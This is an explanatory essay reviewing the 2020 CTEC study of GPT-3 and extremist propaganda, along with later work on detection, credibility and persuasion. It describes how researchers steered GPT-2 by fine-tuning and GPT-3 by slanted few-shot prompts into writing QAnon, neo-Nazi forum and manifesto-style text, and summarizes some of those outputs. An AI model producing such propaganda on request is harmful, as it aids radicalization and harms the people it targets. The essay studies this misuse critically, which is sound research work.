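# McGuffie and Newhouse's 2020 Study of GPT-3 and Extremist Propaganda

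## What led CTEC to test GPT-3?

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, reports tests of GPT-3, a text-writing program that the company OpenAI had opened to selected users that summer. McGuffie and Newhouse worked at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), a research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They found that GPT-3 wrote extremist text much better than its predecessor, GPT-2, and needed only a few examples to do so. They judged OpenAI's safeguards (the filters and access rules that stop people from misusing a model) to be strong. But they warned that someone might build a copy without safeguards, which could be used for radicalization and recruitment on a large scale. By radicalization they meant the process of becoming increasingly committed to violent extremism.

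CTEC had run a similar experiment on GPT-2 in 2019. It returned to the subject within a year because of that experiment and a change in how OpenAI gave people access to its models.

### Language models, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It gives a text of $N$ words the probability $p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$, the product of each word's probability given the earlier words. The program writes synthetic text by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text, about 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

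A language model like GPT-3 will write about almost anything, so a user who wants one kind of text has to steer it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes several ways to do this. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, typically thousands of examples or more, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user includes some examples in the prompt (the text the model has to continue), and the model continues the pattern. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives an instruction but no examples.

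Someone who wants fake product reviews could fine-tune a model on thousands of real ones, but the result would write reviews and little else. With few-shot prompting, the same person could paste in a handful of reviews and ask for another, then paste in recipes and get a recipe. Small models did this badly, but GPT-3 did it well enough to compete with fine-tuned models on some tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, matching or beating the best fine-tuned models working under the same conditions.

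### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model while withholding it from the public, and that alarmist headlines followed.

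OpenAI then settled on a schedule it called staged release. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. The gaps gave researchers time to study each version before the next came out. CTEC was one of four outside institutions that took part in this work, with early access to the larger models. When CTEC announced the partnership, Newhouse said the center wanted to know how extremists might use fine-tuning to radicalize people and spread their message on a larger scale.

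### The 2019 experiment

Newhouse, McGuffie and CTEC's director, Jason Blazakis, reported their results in *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, dated October 2019. They reasoned that extremists might care less about fake news than about volume. Comments under a popular video or replies on a forum can swamp a conversation even if they only loosely relate to the original post, as long as they push the ideology. A model fine-tuned on manifestos might produce large amounts of such text, both to introduce newcomers to a doctrine and to signal to existing members.

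The team assembled four sets of texts, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each, and printed a sample of each model's output. The samples varied a good deal.

| Ideology | Texts used for fine-tuning | Character of the printed sample |
|---|---|---|
| White supremacist | Manifestos by five right-wing attackers | Hostility to Islam, with abrupt shifts and broken sentences |
| Marxist-Leninist | Mao's *Little Red Book*, Lenin's *Imperialism*, Gaddafi's *Green Book*, a 1988 text by Peru's Shining Path | Fluent, abstract argument about dangers to the workers' movement |
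| Anarchist | 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy*, Bob Black's *Anarchy 101* | A policy article on income inequality, with garbled statistics |
| Jihadist | English translations of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State | Religious exhortation with obscure names and nonsensical clauses |

The researchers gave each model the same unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of the model's continuation as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four passages into one document. They made about 50 such documents per model, along with several dozen unprompted samples. They intended the chaining to show how well GPT-2 could recall information and stay coherent over a longer text. It was a poor test of recall, though, because each new prompt was a single sentence and the model no longer had access to the rest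 of the document. Any consistency between passages came mainly from the fine-tuning.

The team saw clear ideological lines when they read the documents. They considered a direct "ideology score" too imprecise, so they measured vocabulary as a proxy. The first measure, tf-idf, finds the words that distinguish one group of texts from others. It usually multiplies how often a term occurs in a text by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ is the number that contain the term, so a word that appears in every text scores zero. The ten highest-scoring terms for each fine-tuned model matched its ideology, while those for ordinary GPT-2 covered many subjects.

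Two further checks sorted the documents by topic. Latent semantic analysis, which groups texts by patterns of shared vocabulary, produced four clusters that matched the ideologies. Latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probable words, did less well. One of its lists included words about imperialism and the proletariat, and another was plainly jihadist. A third consisted largely of words like "say", "time" and "make", and the last included both "European" and "anarchist". The team conceded that right-wing extremism did not emerge as an obvious topic, and anarchism hardly does either on the printed lists.

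Some passages also contradicted the ideology they were supposed to express. One output from the white supremacist model attacked imperialism and called for the destruction of Christianity, then returned to denouncing Islam a few lines later. The researchers traced this to a manifesto whose author presents arguments against Christianity to refute them. The model had reproduced those arguments as if they were the manifesto's own position.

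The evidence shows that four models took on four vocabularies. That is a modest result, since Lenin and al-Baghdadi share so few characteristic words that even clumsy imitations would be easy to tell apart. Plain copying would give the same result, and the training details are a little worrying on that point. The team trained each model for 500 epochs, a figure they chose to prevent overfitting (learning the training texts so closely that the model mostly reproduces them). An epoch normally means one pass through all the texts, and 500 passes over a small library would be more likely to cause overfitting than to prevent it. Perhaps they meant training steps, which are much smaller. Either way, they gave no figure for how much of the output repeated the sources word for word.

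### The Grover test

CTEC also wanted to know whether software could detect this kind of text. It chose Grover, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues had built to both write and detect fake news (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). After training on 5,000 articles written by Grover, the detector distinguished machine-written from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

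CTEC's task was harder because Grover had been trained on news, with no examples of output from the fine-tuned extremist models. Grover was much less accurate on fine-tuned GPT-2 text than on ordinary GPT-2 text, and it labeled most of the fine-tuned text as human. But it hardly ever labeled human text as synthetic, which Newhouse and his colleagues found encouraging. They concluded that with so few false positives, an investigator should be suspicious if a detector flags even one or two percent of the posts from a single network.

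Whether this works depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human-written posts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network has published 1,000 posts and the detector flags 20 of them. If the detector wrongly flags one human-written post in every 1,000, the investigator would expect only one flag had people written everything. The chance of 20 or more would be far below one in a billion, assuming that the errors are independent, which they may not be if one person with an odd style wrote many of the posts. But if the detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written posts, the investigator would expect 20 flags even if people had written everything.

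The argument therefore depends on the false-alarm rate, which CTEC's sample was too small to measure precisely. A detector that makes no mistakes on 100 human texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 human texts without an error, and these should be extremist posts rather than news articles. OpenAI had estimated in August 2019 that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. CTEC's idea relaxes that requirement by allowing the detector to miss many machine-written texts, but the detector would still need a very low false-alarm rate.

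### How OpenAI used the study

Solaiman and colleagues, who included the CTEC study's three authors, reprinted the study as an appendix to their release report. They repeated its vocabulary findings and its argument about low detection rates. They also credited CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning on narrow datasets tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, although the study tested no human readers.

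When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, its accompanying post listed among its main findings that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. The company had said in August that a partner's findings might change its plans, but CTEC's findings evidently did not.

OpenAI had other evidence to support releasing the full GPT-2 model. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave its news stories a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already released, so withholding the full model seemed to offer little protection. Several other groups had also replicated GPT-2 by then. OpenAI had monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse, mostly by people who showed little understanding of machine learning, but no working code. OpenAI (2024) later recalled that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the full model. None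 of this contradicts CTEC's findings. CTEC had shown that a determined group could make propaganda with GPT-2, but had not compared model sizes.

In 2019, CTEC had promised to follow up with a close analysis of the outputs by linguists and a survey to see whether experts and ordinary readers could tell real extremist texts from fake ones. The 2020 paper reports neither, and its conclusion still recommends a survey of believability as future work. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, a later survey of experts by other researchers, is described as the "first rigorous evaluation" of the question, which suggests that CTEC had not published its own survey in any prominent form.

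### From published files to an API

OpenAI changed its release method for GPT-3. In June 2020, it began offering access through an API (application programming interface), which lets users send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back while the model itself stays with the company. OpenAI (2020) said that the API would bring in revenue and that models of this size were too expensive for most people to run. It also said that an API let it respond to misuse, whereas nobody can take back a published model. It said it would cut off access for uses such as radicalization, and it listed the Middlebury Institute among the first research users.

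GPT-3's API also removed one obstacle to misuse, the technical skill needed to run GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that easy interfaces could let unskilled people produce synthetic text. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues were fairly unconcerned about the immediate danger. They reported no successful malicious deployments by the low- and mid-skilled groups they had monitored, and the threat analysts they consulted thought that language models might not be worth a serious investment, partly because methods for controlling their output were still at an early stage.

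McGuffie and Newhouse saw few-shot prompting as the change from GPT-2. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the attackers' manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the means of a group without state backing. The resulting model always sounded like a manifesto and was hard to adapt to jihadist writing. GPT-3 needed only a few tweets, paragraphs or forum posts in the prompt, and a user with access to a hosted copy needed no technical knowledge. Brown and colleagues estimated that the energy to generate 100 pages cost a few cents. Running the model still required hardware on the scale of a large company. CTEC got access through OpenAI's academic program and began feeding the model samples of extremist writing.

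## What did GPT-3 write, and what did that show?

McGuffie and Newhouse collected extremist writing in several formats, nearly all of it right-wing or conspiracist. They gave pieces of it to GPT-3 and judged the output. To avoid cherry-picking, they took each printed example from the first or second run of its prompt. The tests took a few months, according to a post by Newhouse that Gizmodo Australia (2020) reproduced.

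That rule helps less than it seems. If GPT-3 produced a convincing text half the time, two runs would yield at least one convincing text 75% of the time ($1 - 0.5^2$). The rule also doesn't limit the choice of prompts, and McGuffie and Newhouse do not report how many they tried. Their samples show what GPT-3 could write, but not how often it produced text of that quality.

### Questions without examples

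McGuffie and Newhouse began with zero-shot questions, which include no examples in the prompt, to test how much information GPT-3 could produce about extremist groups. One set concerned the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company then fighting in Syria. GPT-3 correctly identified its commander as Dmitry Utkin, a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It also correctly described the group's support for the Syrian government. McGuffie and Newhouse called the information "generally correct".

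Most of GPT-3's biography of Utkin was wrong or has no support in standard accounts. GPT-3 wrote that he was born in 1971, held a seat in the Russian parliament, and served as deputy to the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. The European Union's sanctions listing, on its legal database EUR-Lex, gives his birth year as 1970 and describes him as a reserve lieutenant colonel. Meduza's *The other founder* (2023) describes service in a special forces brigade based in Pskov, then mercenary work from 2013. Neither source mentions parliament or a Chechen post. GPT-3 also wrote that Wagner had operated in Syria since 2013, but Mapping Militants, a research project that profiles armed groups, dates Wagner's founding to 2014. Utkin did go to Syria in 2013 with an earlier company, the Slavonic Corps, so GPT-3 may have merged the two companies.

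The answers about the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi group founded in 2015, were better. GPT-3 described the group's aims correctly, named Brandon Russell as its founder and traced it to Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum. It listed three other members, and the Mapping Militants profile of the group confirms all three. It left out that one of them killed the other two in 2017, which is probably why their names were in the news.

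GPT-3 then placed Russell at Florida State University. He attended the University of South Florida, according to the George Washington University Program on Extremism's *Atomwaffen Division (AWD)* and WUSF's *Leader of Tampa neo-Nazi group convicted of plotting Maryland power grid attack* (2025). GPT-3 also described James Mason, who wrote Atomwaffen Division's central text, *Siege*, as leader of the American Nazi Party. Mason was a former member of that party, but he led the National Socialist Liberation Front. When asked which author Atomwaffen Division idolizes, GPT-3 answered Hitler, but Mason would have been the better answer.

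McGuffie and Newhouse wrote that these answers had "a high degree of accuracy", but they do not describe checking them. GPT-3 was good at names and associations but unreliable on the details of people's lives, and it wrote both in the same confident tone. Such errors matter less to a propagandist, who has little need for Utkin's correct date of birth, than to someone posing as an Atomwaffen member, who might be exposed by a mistake about Mason.

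### Three slanted examples

The paper's best-known experiment concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts by someone who claimed access to government secrets. Its followers believe that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of child-abusing satanists. McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 the same questions about QAnon twice, first with no examples and then after giving it three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view.

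| Question | Answer with no examples | Answer after three slanted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is QAnon really a military intelligence official? | There is no evidence of it, and the clues are vague | Yes, an insider exposing the "Deep State" |
| What does QAnon say about John F. Kennedy Jr.? | That Kennedy faked his death and is in hiding | The "Deep State" murdered Kennedy |
| What is the goal of the Rothschilds, according to QAnon? | Reports a claim that QAnon has posted | Asserts an antisemitic conspiracy theory as fact |
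| Is QAnon antisemitic? | It has posted antisemitic comments | No, it only opposes the "Deep State" |

The change follows from next-word prediction. Given only a question $q$, GPT-3 draws its answer $a$ from $p_\theta(a \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and a neutral summary is a likely answer. When three slanted examples $e_1, e_2, e_3$ come before the question, the parameters stay the same, but GPT-3 draws from $p_\theta(a \mid e_1, e_2, e_3, q)$, and the most likely answer is one in the same voice as the examples.

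GPT-3 did not need the 10 to 12 hours of training that CTEC had spent on GPT-2, because it could already write about QAnon in several voices and the prompt only had to select one. McGuffie and Newhouse put the time this took at "a few seconds", which is around ten thousand times faster, not counting the time spent writing the examples. However, the effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt, and GPT-3 could accept only a limited amount of text.

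Some of the printed answers are weaker evidence than they look. The third question in the sample is about who QAnon is, and the answer describes a high-level government insider. Since McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 three examples, they presumably wrote that answer themselves, but Undark's *How Does ChatGPT — and Its Maker — Handle Vaccine Conspiracies?* quoted it as one of GPT-3's troubling replies. GPT-3's next answer, about military intelligence, is "Yes" followed by the same sentence, so GPT-3 could have copied it. The denial of antisemitism is better evidence, because none of the three examples addresses that question.

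McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that GPT-3 combined factual knowledge of what QAnon's followers believe with the followers' worldview. The Kennedy answers count against this, because in one he is alive and in hiding, and in the other the "Deep State" has killed him. The examples changed the supposed belief as well as the tone, so GPT-3 was better at sounding like a believer than at stating the doctrine consistently. But it also sounded like a believer on subjects that the examples had not covered. When the researchers asked whether people should get vaccinated against "the virus", GPT-3 answered no and claimed that vaccines are used for sterilization.

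### Forum threads, Russian posts and manifestos

McGuffie and Newhouse were more worried about private forums than about question-and-answer systems, because people mostly radicalize through contact with others. They chose the forum Iron March, which had over 1,200 accounts between 2011 and 2017 and gave rise to several violent groups. They removed the formatting from an antisemitic thread and had GPT-3 continue it. GPT-3 added posts under new user numbers, and these posts agreed with the earlier ones and elaborated on them.

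GPT-3 then wrote new threads from short descriptions. In one, a supposed Australian branch of Atomwaffen appeals for recruits and a user in Perth asks for an invitation. In another, a user complains about racial "degeneracy", and a third describes how to manipulate women into sexual servitude. McGuffie and Newhouse took the threads as evidence that GPT-3 could supply several viewpoints within one ideology. But only the first thread has more than two participants, and part of it was their own prompt. The last two threads each consist of an opening post with no replies, and the "degeneracy" post repeats the same point. GPT-3 had clearly picked up the format and the hostility, but these samples are too short to show whether it could sustain a long discussion among distinct people.

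For the Russian test, the researchers gave GPT-3 two real antisemitic comments with English labels, then asked in English for comments on other topics. GPT-3 wrote seven one-sentence comments. Some repeated conspiracy theories about Jews or the harvesting of human blood. Others were milder, such as a claim that Crimea belongs to the Russian people. McGuffie and Newhouse acknowledged that the grammar was worse than in English. The comment on who the enemy is translates roughly as "the true enemy of all the enemies of mankind", which would make this enemy an ally of mankind. Someone who knows no Russian could get slogans this way but couldn't spot the bad ones.

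In the last test, the researchers returned to manifestos, the subject of the GPT-2 study. They gave GPT-3 the opening paragraph of the manifesto by the gunman who killed shoppers in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. They report that GPT-3 then produced a series of polemics in various styles. The longest is labeled as the work of the Christchurch attacker, who murdered worshippers at two New Zealand mosques that year. It closely follows his real manifesto, including the biographical details.

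Most likely, either McGuffie and Newhouse pasted the passage in as a second example, or GPT-3 memorized the text during training and reproduced it. The first explanation would fit the sample's title, which refers to "manifestos" in the plural. The paper marks prompts in bold, but plain-text copies lose the bold, so their readers cannot tell which explanation is right. In either case, the passage would not be evidence that GPT-3 could compose its own manifesto. Reproducing a banned manifesto on request would also be a problem, but a different one, since anyone who wants the original can look for it.

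That leaves two short passages, in the styles of a "sovereign citizen" (someone who denies that the law applies to them) and an anarchist opposed to modern technology. Both are fluent and fairly generic. Each is labelled as written just before an attack, but neither mentions one. VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them* reported that GPT-3's manifestos gave instructions on matters such as making weapons. This misread McGuffie and Newhouse, who were describing real manifestos in general.

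### Where the material could have come from

GPT-3 could do all this because of its training data, which according to Undark included Wikipedia, books, articles that Reddit users had voted up, and part of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. News reports and encyclopedia entries would be enough to explain the answers about Atomwaffen, but imitating how extremists talk to each other probably requires training on some of their own writing.

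In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimated how much of that writing gets into training data. They studied Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) assembled to train the OLMo series of models. Dolma draws heavily on Common Crawl, an archive of the web, so it gives a reasonable idea of what such an archive contains, although it is not GPT-3's training data and appeared several years later.

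They used several language models to search a random sample of 200,000 documents for extremist speech, applying the UK government's definition and two from researchers. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then checked the flagged documents. With all three definitions combined, the most selective of the first models flagged 390 documents, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217. Mattheis, who studies extremism, read 30 of the confirmed texts closely. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and six more were hate speech. The rest included news reports, violent or partisan writing, and local political arguments that were hard to classify without more context.

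About half of the confirmed texts were therefore extremist or hateful, which implies roughly 100 in the sample, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents other than computer code, so the same rate would give 2.5 million extremist or hateful texts. Nikolaev and Mattheis allowed for a tenfold overcount and estimated hundreds of thousands.

This margin seems ample. Only 30 texts were read by hand, so the true share of extremist or hateful ones could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%, but that changes the total by much less than a factor of ten. The figure also omits extremist documents that the models missed, which the researchers had no good way to find, so they describe it as a lower bound.

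Openly extremist sites contributed only one document each to the sample, and more came from comments on message boards and general information sites. Two documents came from an archive where journalists had published leaked chats from extremist Discord servers, so private conversations can reach a language model when people expose them. The 30 texts included no jihadist propaganda, only one news story about a jihadist attack. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove jihadist propaganda more strictly because governments list jihadist groups as terrorist organizations.

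If its data had a similar gap, GPT-3 might have been worse at writing jihadist text than right-wing text. McGuffie and Newhouse printed no Islamist sample from GPT-3, so CTEC's paper can't show whether it was.

### From convincing text to radicalization

To connect these outputs with radicalization, McGuffie and Newhouse adopted a definition from the Danish Security and Intelligence Service. It describes a psychological process in which a person questions the existing order, moves toward a one-sided worldview and builds a new identity around it. The person then feels personally responsible for changing things and becomes willing to use violence. They drew on earlier research for four characteristics of online content that can advance this process:

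- It builds a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside a narrow ideology.
- It looks like real engagement in a large movement, even if the movement is small.
- It makes use of anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often and makes synthetic text harder to recognize.
- It transmits knowledge and narratives regularly and consistently, in ways that affect people's thoughts, feelings and behavior.

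The list is sensible, but a handful of samples can address only the first item: the Iron March threads imitate a group with a shared identity. An impression of a large movement depends on how many posts appear and whether people notice that they come from one source. Anonymity depends on the forum rather than on GPT-3. Regular transmission takes weeks or months of posting. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended testing forums filled entirely with synthetic text and run with little human curation, which would have covered much more of their framework.

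McGuffie and Newhouse's next section, "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy", contains two paragraphs of argument and no results. They did not score the samples against the four characteristics, compare them with posts by real extremists or show them to any readers. They also did not run GPT-2 on the same prompts, so their claim of a large improvement rests on their experience with the earlier model. The improvement was probably real, as anyone who has read output from both models would expect. But "efficacy" means an effect on people, and their only evidence of that is their own judgment as specialists. Their judgment has some value because they knew this material well, but knowing which posts GPT-3 had written could have influenced it.

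### The warning and the recommendations

The paper warned that if copies of GPT-3 had no safeguards, successful use by extremists would be "likely" and would require little experimentation. McGuffie and Newhouse praised OpenAI's safeguards but did not describe them or report whether any filter had blocked a prompt. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI was still experimenting with "toxicity filters" at the time and hoped to catch antisemitic text while letting through neutral writing about Judaism.

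CTEC generated all its samples, including the antisemitic ones, through OpenAI's API. OpenAI had approved the research, and an extremist using the same prompts without approval might have lost access quickly. Still, the samples suggest that protection against misuse depended mainly on OpenAI controlling who could use GPT-3 and monitoring what they did with it, neither of which the experiments tested.

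McGuffie and Newhouse also considered that the danger might be smaller because extremists distrust outsiders and may become suspicious of anonymous posts once they learn about synthetic text. They replied that distrust can also help a propagandist, citing the historian Timothy Snyder, who argues that the Russian broadcaster RT gained from telling its audience that all media lie. The comparison is limited because RT's viewers know whose channel they are watching. A forum member who discovers that several online comrades are a program may react differently.

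McGuffie and Newhouse recommended strong safeguards by developers, public education about synthetic text, and easy-to-use detection tools that come with the models. They also wanted online communities to place more value on identified and verified sources, and they called for public campaigns like those over facial recognition. Some of these measures fit the threat poorly. Developer safeguards and built-in detectors depend on a cooperative developer, but the main threat in the paper was a copy run by someone who would not cooperate. Public education and detection by platforms would still be useful in that case. Verified sources would help on mainstream social media, but probably much less on the anonymous boards that worried McGuffie and Newhouse most.

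## How was the paper received, and would such text convince readers?

When the paper came out in September 2020, reporters were most interested in the QAnon experiment. Newhouse had encouraged this by announcing on Twitter that the team had "intentionally built a Q bot", and Gizmodo focused its article on the two sets of answers. The examples in the prompt did not change GPT-3's parameters, but Gizmodo wrote that the researchers had "trained" it on conspiracy content, and VentureBeat described prompts as a way of fine-tuning it. McGuffie and Newhouse had invited this mistake by writing that few-shot learning lets a user "fine-tune the model" with a longer prompt. The error makes the Q bot sound more permanent and harder to make than it was.

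### Influence on later research

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made early use of the paper in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued against the race to build ever larger language models. They used it to show what someone with no interest in the truth could do with fluent text. They cited McGuffie and Newhouse for GPT-3's ability to write as a conspiracy theorist, and said an extremist group could fill a recruitment board with the results, making newcomers feel that they were among many like-minded people. This last effect is plausible, but neither team had tested it, so the citation gave the claim a wider audience without adding evidence.

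General surveys of the risks seem to have given extremism less attention. Stéphane Baele, a political scientist who studies extremist language, reviewed the field in a 2022 guide for CREST, a British research center on security threats. The review included DeepMind's survey of language-model risks (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021), Stanford's long report on foundation models (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021) and a Georgetown University study of GPT-3 and disinformation (Buchanan and colleagues, 2021). Apart from McGuffie and Newhouse, Baele wrote, none of the existing work "seriously considers this risk". Baele was introducing a study meant to fill this gap and so had a reason to stress it. But Baele made much the same complaint after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, telling a reporter for Context's *Pro-Islamic State AI-generated video follows Moscow attack* that many risk assessments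 treat the problem only "in a cursory way". If Baele is right, the paper did little to get extremism serious attention in the general surveys, whether or not they cited it.

The paper's influence on terrorism research is easier to document. Baele called it a "much-needed first exploration" and took up a question it had left open, whether a model could write extremist text that specialists would believe. Baele's method came from Buchanan and colleagues, who had proposed "human-machine teams" in which a person selects and corrects what the model writes. In a 2026 handbook chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele credited McGuffie and Newhouse with "a first demonstration" that a large language model could easily produce extremist content, though CTEC's own GPT-2 experiment better fits that description. Baele also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had provoked into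 posting racist messages in 2016.

Most of this traceable influence comes through one researcher and a few collaborators. Worry about such propaganda had become common by 2026, when CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, listed propaganda "at scale and speed" among at least four concerns in recent papers. But other people had worried about cheap synthetic text before McGuffie and Newhouse, and anyone who used a chatbot after 2022 could have had the same idea without reading their study.

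Some of those who cite the paper also describe it wrongly. In the CREST guide, Baele wrote that OpenAI had commissioned it and that it had tested GPT-2. McGuffie and Newhouse tested GPT-3, and they report only that OpenAI's academic program gave them access. "Commissioned" suggests that OpenAI chose the question and perhaps paid for the study. The 2026 chapter and Baele and Brace's 2024 report, *AI Extremism*, also use the word. The GPT-2 error is worse because it hides the paper's main point, that GPT-3, unlike GPT-2, did not need fine-tuning. Baele also wrote that nobody had evaluated what fine-tuning could do for extremist text. CTEC had fine-tuned GPT-2 on such text in 2019, though it had not asked any readers whether they believed the results.

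### Can specialists tell the difference?

Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz did ask readers, in an experiment called *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, which concerns whether synthetic text can pass as genuine. Text that passes as genuine may still not change anyone's opinion, much less radicalize anyone.

Extremist writing is hard to imitate because each group has its own slang and habits of phrasing, which Baele and Brace compare to a cryptolect, or secret language. A general model tends to get these wrong. Baele and Naserian therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on genuine texts, including white supremacist writing, Islamic State (ISIS) magazines and posts by incels, men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. They limited themselves to the time and resources that an extremist group might have.

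They generated thousands of texts, many of which were what Baele called "junk". Most of the others became credible only after someone who knew the group's language made small corrections, such as fixing muddled geography. A small minority looked highly credible straight away. GPT-3 was good at matching insults to enemies and at telling short stories, but its longer texts needed more correction.

McGuffie and Newhouse had been more impressed than Baele, who concluded that nobody could mass-produce truly convincing extremist prose with an unmodified model. They thought that short prompts, with very little experimentation, produced text that "would believably appear" in far-right communities. The judgments differ partly because McGuffie and Newhouse assessed their own samples, while Baele wanted text that would pass inspection by outsiders who knew the genre. The judgments also concern different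 uses. Baele expected a group to write its official website by hand and perhaps use synthetic posts to fill an unofficial Telegram channel, where a few odd sentences would do less damage.

Baele, Naserian and Katz ran two surveys of academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of the language of ISIS or incels. One survey used paragraphs from ISIS magazines and the other used incel forum posts. The academics first had to separate ISIS or incel texts from other texts, without knowing that a model had written some of them. They attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of evaluations and genuine ones in 86%. In a second task, the researchers warned the academics that some texts were synthetic, but the academics still did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

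The second task is more informative because the academics were looking for fakes and still could not reliably find them. The 87% shows mainly that GPT-3 had captured ISIS's themes and style, since someone with no reason to suspect a forgery will naturally attribute a paragraph full of ISIS themes to ISIS.

It is unclear how precise these results are, because the CREST guide gives neither the number of experts nor the number of evaluations. With 100 evaluations each of fake and genuine paragraphs, chance alone could easily create or hide a gap of several points between them. Estimating the gap to within five points would take about 350 of each, and more if the same few experts rated many texts. Baele also doesn't say in the guide whether the team removed the junk and corrected the rest before drawing its sample. If it did, the 87% applies to what GPT-3 and a knowledgeable editor could write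 together.

The academics also read isolated passages, whereas regulars on a forum can reply to a post, question its author and compare it with the account's earlier posts. Regulars might eventually detect a fake that would fool an academic, although most of them are not looking for fakes.

Tests on ordinary readers support the same conclusion, though with easier material. In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, according to a summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on news by people and by six language models, and found no statistically significant difference in how participants rated the two. This does not prove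 that readers see no difference, but any difference was evidently too small to help them much. News and everyday tweets contain no secret language for a model to get wrong, so we can infer little from these results about a closed neo-Nazi forum.

### Effects on opinion

Readers can be fooled about who wrote a text and still reject what it says. The best evidence that GPT-3 could change their opinions comes from a study of state propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to set the style. This prompt closely resembled CTEC's QAnon prompt, which also had three examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles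 per topic, and the researchers discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long.

In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. To provide a baseline, respondents also gave their opinions on the other four topics without reading anything. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

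| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

Without any human selection, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points, about 83% as much as the originals. Removing the two articles out of 18 that did not make the intended claim made the difference from the originals statistically insignificant. Rewriting the prompts in better English had a similar effect.

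The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers themselves to pick the best articles, so some may have scored well only because their readers happened to be more inclined to agree. A propagandist would have to run a similar survey first, or guess which articles were best. The originals were also a low standard for comparison, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy and barely half thought them well written.

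A jump of 19 points after a few hundred words is less alarming if, as is likely, many respondents had never thought about who would pay for the wall. Someone who has just read that Saudi Arabia promised money can agree that it did without changing their outlook much. The researchers asked straight after the reading and then, rightly, told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect would have lasted. They expected repeated exposure to many articles to have a stronger effect than one.

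Propagandists had meanwhile begun using language models themselves. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and RT, and changed little but the name of the source. From September 20 they had a language model rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They accidentally published some of the model's notes, one of which named GPT-3, while others revealed instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favor Republicans. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, presumably to decide which to use.

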